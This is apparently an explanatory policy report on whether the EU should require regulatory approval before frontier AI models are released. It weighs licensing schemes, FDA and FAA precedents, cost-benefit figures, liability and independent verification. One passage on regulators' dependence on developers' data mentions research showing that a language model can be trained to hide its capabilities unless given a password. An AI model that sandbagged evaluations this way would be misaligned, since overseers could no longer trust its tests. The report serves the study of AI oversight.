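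The legal basis for Hungary's proposal is also weak under the current Act. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model, but not to place a permanent team inside a company. The Commission might argue that a request to reduce a risk under Article 93 can include pausing a training run, but the company would answer that Article 2(8) exempts a model still in research. Legislators would almost certainly have to amend the Act to give the Frontier AI Safety Team a reliable power to stop development.

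An amendment could also face a legal challenge. The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that improve the EU's internal market. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because parts of it did not help trade between member states. A company could make a similar argument against rules for models that nobody sells. The legislators could reply that developers use internal models to build products for the European market, and that 27 different sets of national rules on AI laboratories would obstruct that market.

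The EU could introduce embedded evaluators without a new law if the evaluators had no power to stop development. A later version of the Code could provide for them. Its provisions would bind only signatories, and it would still be unclear whether they covered a research model that never reaches the market.

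## Would a true approval requirement work better?

If legislators gave a public team the power to stop a company's work, they could go further and require an authority's consent before every release. Whether that would improve on the present law depends on how well the authority could tell dangerous models from safe ones, and on the consequences of its mistakes.

### Licences and gates

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for regulating the most capable models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and models spread quickly. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though authorship did not imply agreement with every claim.

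They considered two ways to enforce safety standards. One is to have a supervisory authority find and punish violations, which is roughly what the EU does now. The other is to require a licence to deploy the most capable models, and possibly to develop them. A deployment licence would control when customers get a model. Only a development licence would have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

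A licence can cover a company, as a banking licence does, or a single product, as a medicine's does. A licensed company could release one model after another as long as it kept its licence, while product approval would require a new decision for each model.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a product-approval scheme for the United States, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A new federal agency would run the scheme, which would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It would not normally cover the American company's hypothetical model, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

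For most models above the threshold, a board would make the decisions. Its members would be independent machine-learning experts, the agency's senior inspectors and officials, and any consultants the board called in. A model would have to pass four gates.

| Gate | What the company submits | What the agency or its board decides |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the process | The amount of computation it plans to use | Whether the scheme covers the model |
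| Before training | The design, training data and timetable, predictions of the model's abilities during training, and plans for safety and security | Whether training may begin |
| Before the final tests | The finished model and a plan of experiments | Whether success in these experiments would show that the model is ready |
| Before release | The results, with an argument for each requirement | Whether the company may release the model, to whom and with which safeguards |

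The predictions are the most unusual part. During training, the company tests saved versions of the model and compares the results with the range it predicted. If the model is far more capable than predicted, the company must improve its security, and the board may pause training.

While training continues, the agency writes the requirements that the model must meet. In aviation, such requirements come from imagining what could go wrong. For example, pilots might lose consciousness, so a flight attendant must have an emergency way into the cockpit. New designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32.

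The company then runs the experiments. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company in advance which ones. If the evidence for a requirement falls short, the company can run more tests, change the model or ask for approval of a narrower use. After release, the agency can inspect the company, fine it, or suspend or revoke the approval.

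*Certified Safe* doesn't include the list of requirements for AI models, which its author expected to be longer than the report itself. The scheme specifies who decides and when, but largely leaves open what counts as a safe model.

### The American plan to vet models

Licensing AI had powerful supporters in the United States well before 2026. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing requirement. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also proposed licences that would depend on testing before release.

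In early May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to develop ways for the government to get early access to new models and vet them before release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that under one option the National Security Agency and two other security offices would oversee the review, but wouldn't necessarily block a release. A headline about vetting could suggest that the plan required approval when it did not, as the common account of the EU's rules does.

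Hatheway objected that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that companies shouldn't help design their own supervision. Such a review can still be useful if it warns the government of a threat, but the company decides how to respond.

The day after the newspaper's report, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and all of the agreements are voluntary.

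By mid-September the debate had produced no approval requirement. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reported that Trump had dismissed the alarm about AI safety. Yet his government had been willing to stop a model when it ordered Fable 5 offline in June, though no procedure had required it to decide before release whether to allow the model.

### What approval would add

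US drug regulation shows why a law might require evidence of safety before release. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic solvent, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. At first, a company could sell the drug if the regulator didn't object within 60 days. Since 1962, companies have had to prove that the drug works as well, and wait for the regulator to approve it.

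Under the AI Act, a systemic-risk model can go on sale while the AI Office still has doubts about it. With an approval requirement, the company would have to resolve those doubts first, and it would lose money every week until it did.

An approval requirement would also change which tests are worth paying for. At present, a weak test can work in a provider's favour. If an authority refused to accept weak tests, the provider would need a strong one to get its model approved. But if the authority could not recognise a weak test, the requirement would give companies a reason to design tests that are easy to pass.

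In 2024, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examined whether the agency could be a model for AI regulation. *Certified Safe* reports that they expected companies to test more when a regulator sets a higher standard than the companies would set themselves. They also thought drug companies had a reason to behave well, because their future profits depend on a steady stream of approvals. The same should hold for AI developers, whose models fall behind competitors' even faster than drugs do.

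Carpenter and Ezell also pointed out that approval works in a world of "large samples and well-defined risks", which is a poor description of AI. Researchers can count heart attacks among thousands of patients in a drug trial, but they cannot run a similar trial to count catastrophes caused by AI. The poison of 1937 is a favourable example for approval partly because one simple laboratory test would have found it.

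### Objections, and how far the answers go

*Certified Safe* grades twelve practical problems with its own scheme and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval won't succeed without much more work. Two of the five concern the standard of safety. Nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements, or how to show reliably that a model meets each one.

For a commercial space launch, the FAA requires that the expected number of casualties from certain hazards not exceed 0.0001. No one can calculate such a figure for a language model. Regulators may also assume that future accidents will resemble past ones, when a new technology may cause harm in a way that nobody has seen.

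The lack of a standard is also a problem under the current law, because the Code of Practice lets each company set its own thresholds. An authority could at least apply one threshold to every company, even if it had little evidence for choosing it. But a vague standard causes more problems when release depends on it, because a company wouldn't know what evidence was enough and a court could hardly tell whether a refusal was justified.

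Experts who could review AI models are scarce, and an approving authority with too few of them would keep companies waiting. The FAA's aircraft certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, while 38 people at the AI Office work on AI safety. According to Hatheway, nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector.

One answer is that few models would need approval, because training a frontier model is so expensive. Applicants could also pay fees, which would let the authority hire more people. Companies provided slightly more than half of the $4.6 billion for medical product safety in the FDA's 2024 budget. But the authority might become reluctant to offend the companies that fund it.

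The number of models may not stay small. According to a 2024 projection in *Certified Safe*, the cost of training a model with the abilities expected at 10^26 operations would fall from over $150 million to $1 million by 2028. If the authority keeps its compute threshold, more and more companies will cross it. If it raises the threshold, it will miss models that have become dangerous with less computation. *Certified Safe* counts this among the deep problems. It would be worse in the EU, where the threshold is lower.

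**Dependence on the developer's data.** If a regulator relies on a company's tests, the company can deceive it into approving a product. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million cars that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned of the software in 2015, when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions and told them. Researchers have shown that a developer can similarly train a language model to appear less capable unless the user enters a password.

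The FAA's record is mixed. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. This figure excludes the 346 people who died when two FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Boeing later paid over $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. Requiring approval makes it harder for a company to deceive the regulator, but also gives it more to gain by doing so.

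Repeating some of the tests in secret and protecting whistleblowers would help, but neither would easily expose a company that used an unapproved model only internally. This is another deep problem. A strict rule on release could make such use more common, because a company waiting for approval would still want to profit from its best model.

If approval took as long as it can for a new drug, an AI model would often be out of date by the time it was released. The EU's medicines agency has up to 210 days, or 30 weeks, to review a drug. Epoch AI has found that the lead in model capability changed hands about every seven weeks, so it would change about four times during a review of that length.

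A review need not take that long. The agency in *Certified Safe* would plan the tests during training and check results as they came in. Suppose an authority did this with the American company's model and needed 30 working days after the last test on 11 June 2027. It would decide on 23 July, delaying the launch by 22 days. That delay is still almost half of a typical seven-week lead. If every competitor had to wait equally long, the order of release would not change, but customers would get every model about three weeks later.

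Companies change their models after release, sometimes to fix a weakness. If every change needed approval, a model with a dangerous weakness could stay in use while the authority reviewed the fix. If changes were exempt, a company could end up selling a model substantially different from the one the authority had examined.

*Certified Safe* proposes a compromise in which a company would tell the agency before fine-tuning a model for safety or security, keep selling the model in the meantime, and repeat some of the tests if the change is significant. This is sensible for small repairs. But someone still has to judge which changes are significant, and AISI's results for the two versions of Mythos Preview suggest that a new version can have abilities its predecessor lacked.

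An approval requirement would favour established companies. If one approval costs €20 million, a company with a turnover of €20 billion pays 0.1 per cent of its turnover, while one with a turnover of €500 million pays 4 per cent. Established companies would also know the officials and the paperwork. Their support for licensing may therefore be partly self-interested.

*Certified Safe* argues that this problem is easy to solve, because the scheme covers only very expensive models and the government could subsidise newcomers. That is less reassuring in Europe, where the newcomer is likely to be a European developer trying to catch up with established American or Chinese competitors.

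### What the mistakes would cost

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose companies develop 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. An authority's test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the 950 safe ones.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

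The test reduces the share of dangerous models on the market from 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, but 95 of the 135 models it blocks, or 70 per cent, are safe.

To weigh the two results, let D be the cost of releasing a dangerous model and S the cost of blocking a safe one. Without the test, the 50 dangerous models cost 50D. With it, the mistakes cost 10D + 95S. Approval is therefore better if

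40D > 95S, or D > 2.375 × S.

If blocking a safe model costs €100 million, an approval requirement is worthwhile once a dangerous release costs more than €237.5 million. At €1 billion per dangerous release, the requirement prevents €40 billion of damage at a cost of €9.5 billion. At €150 million per release, it prevents only €6 billion of damage, which is less than the requirement costs.

If each of the 865 models that pass also loses €20 million while waiting, the delay adds €17.3 billion to the cost of requiring approval, which is then worthwhile only if a dangerous release would cost more than €670 million. But a company whose safe model fails can usually come back with better evidence, so the authority's mistake costs the company a few months of sales rather than the model's full value.

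The result also depends on how good the test is, how many models are dangerous and what would happen without approval. The following table leaves out the losses caused by delay.

| Assumption | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models blocked | Approval pays if D is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 95 | 2.4 × S |
| Stricter test that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 20% | 45 | 190 | 4.2 × S |
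| Only 10 of the 1,000 models are dangerous | 8 | 99 | 12.4 × S |
| Companies would already have held back 20 of the dangerous models and 20 of the safe ones that the test blocks | 20 more | 75 more | 3.8 × S |

The last row is the fairest comparison with the AI Act, because providers already have to test their models and hold back those that fail. An approving authority should be credited only with blocking dangerous models that providers would otherwise have released.

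The stricter test is still better than no test if releasing a dangerous model does more than 4.2 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. But compared with the original test, it stops only 5 more dangerous models and blocks 95 more safe ones. Making the test stricter is therefore worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

For catastrophic risks, the answer depends on how likely a dangerous model is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows that probability, and much of the disagreement about approval is about it. If a dangerous model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing €1 trillion in damage, its expected cost is €10 billion, or 100 times S, and approval is worth its cost in every row. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is €100 million, the same as S, and approval isn't worth its cost in any row.

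The authority would also struggle to learn how good its test was. If it reviewed 20 models a year, it would need 50 years to review 1,000, and on average only one model a year would be dangerous. If it approved a dangerous model, everyone might find out, but it would not know which of the models it had blocked were safe, because nobody would have used them. Officials would therefore have a reason to refuse models even when refusal would do more harm than approval.

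### Europe's position

The EU has few frontier AI developers, so most applicants for approval would be foreign. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that, for this reason, some members of the European Parliament doubted that Europe could shape the AI race.

The EU's leverage is access to its market. Suppose an American company earns €4 billion of its €20 billion annual turnover in the EU. It would probably accept a three-week wait for approval to keep that revenue. It would be less likely to accept a condition that made its product worse everywhere or revealed its methods to competitors. If it refused, it could offer Europeans an older model or nothing.

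AI companies already release some products late in the EU or not at all. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the US and UK in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection authority had asked for more information. Meta's Llama 4 licence and Europe's late access to Mythos are more recent examples. These cases show that companies are willing to treat Europe separately, but not how many releases an approval requirement would delay, because none of them involved such a requirement and the companies had various reasons.

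The delay can itself be dangerous. If American banks can use a new model to find flaws in their software and European banks can't, attackers may target the European banks. An EU refusal also wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using the model against a hospital in Lyon. If keeping a dangerous model off the EU market prevented only a quarter of the harm it would do to Europeans, a dangerous release in the original example would have to do 9.5 times as much harm as blocking a safe model to justify the requirement, instead of 2.4 times. The requirement would prevent more harm if companies improved their models worldwide to satisfy European rules, which is plausible when maintaining two versions is expensive.

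In her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen chose persuasion instead. She endorsed the call to "pace the frontier" and warned of self-improving models and of hacking on an unprecedented scale. She promised to invite the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She also announced joint work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating and verifying models, early warning and AI security.

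Reuters described this as support for a pause, but the words it quotes are about slowing down. Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026) quotes her as calling the AI Act "crucial" because it lets the EU help shape global safety efforts. None of these reports mentions a plan for approving models. A rule that covered only release would in any case do little about self-improving models, because a company can use them internally to build their successors. To address that use, the EU would need something like the training gate in *Certified Safe*, but most of the training takes place outside its territory.

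The speech also contained an argument against delay. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports her view that Europe can get the most value from AI without developing the leading models itself. It calls this a major shift from 2025, when European AI was supposed to be essential to the continent's independence. To benefit from other countries' models, Europe's factories and hospitals need them soon after release. European leaders were still looking for a balance in November. They met the head of Mistral and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in Dublin and discussed how to build an AI industry and develop the technology responsibly, according to *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (Euronews, 2026).

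### Liability and verification as alternatives

Legislators could instead rely on liability law, which would let companies decide whether to release a model and make them pay for the damage it causes. Nobody would have to define a safe model in advance or wait for a regulator's approval, and a company that knows more than the authorities would have a reason to act on what it knows. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data caused by a defective product, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

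Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim and a company able to pay. It is much weaker against catastrophes. Suppose a company worth €50 billion releases a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing €1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is €10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only €500 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. After a cyberattack, victims may also find it hard to prove which model the criminals used, or that a defect in it caused the damage.

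Stronger verification would address a different weakness of the present law, its reliance on what companies report about themselves. The AI Office could repeat a secret sample of a company's tests, keep some tests of its own that no developer has seen, and check records of the computation used. Embedded evaluators could supply evidence from before release. Hatheway wants a network of independent research institutes outside the AI Office, with their own computers and stable funding, to test models before and after release and publish the results.

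Verification wouldn't delay a launch, so its mistakes would do less harm. If the AI Office wrongly suspected a safe model, the company would have to answer questions but could keep selling the model. If the AI Office found a real danger three weeks after launch, customers would have been exposed for three weeks, but the company could still switch the model off.

An approving authority would need the same tests, experts and access. *Certified Safe* treats better evaluation methods, clearer conditions for release and better tracking of computation as the most urgent preparations for its scheme. All three would also help the AI Office enforce the current law, so the EU has good reason to begin with verification even if it never introduces approval. If the AI Office can't yet detect a poor evaluation, giving it the power to approve models would mostly add delay.

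The argument for waiting is much stronger when a company wants to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. For these releases, the EU could borrow the waiting period from its merger rules. The provider would submit its full test results and could publish the weights after 25 working days unless the Commission objected. An understaffed office couldn't block a release indefinitely by failing to respond, as it could under an approval requirement. But the waiting period would offer little protection unless someone at the AI Office had time to read the results.
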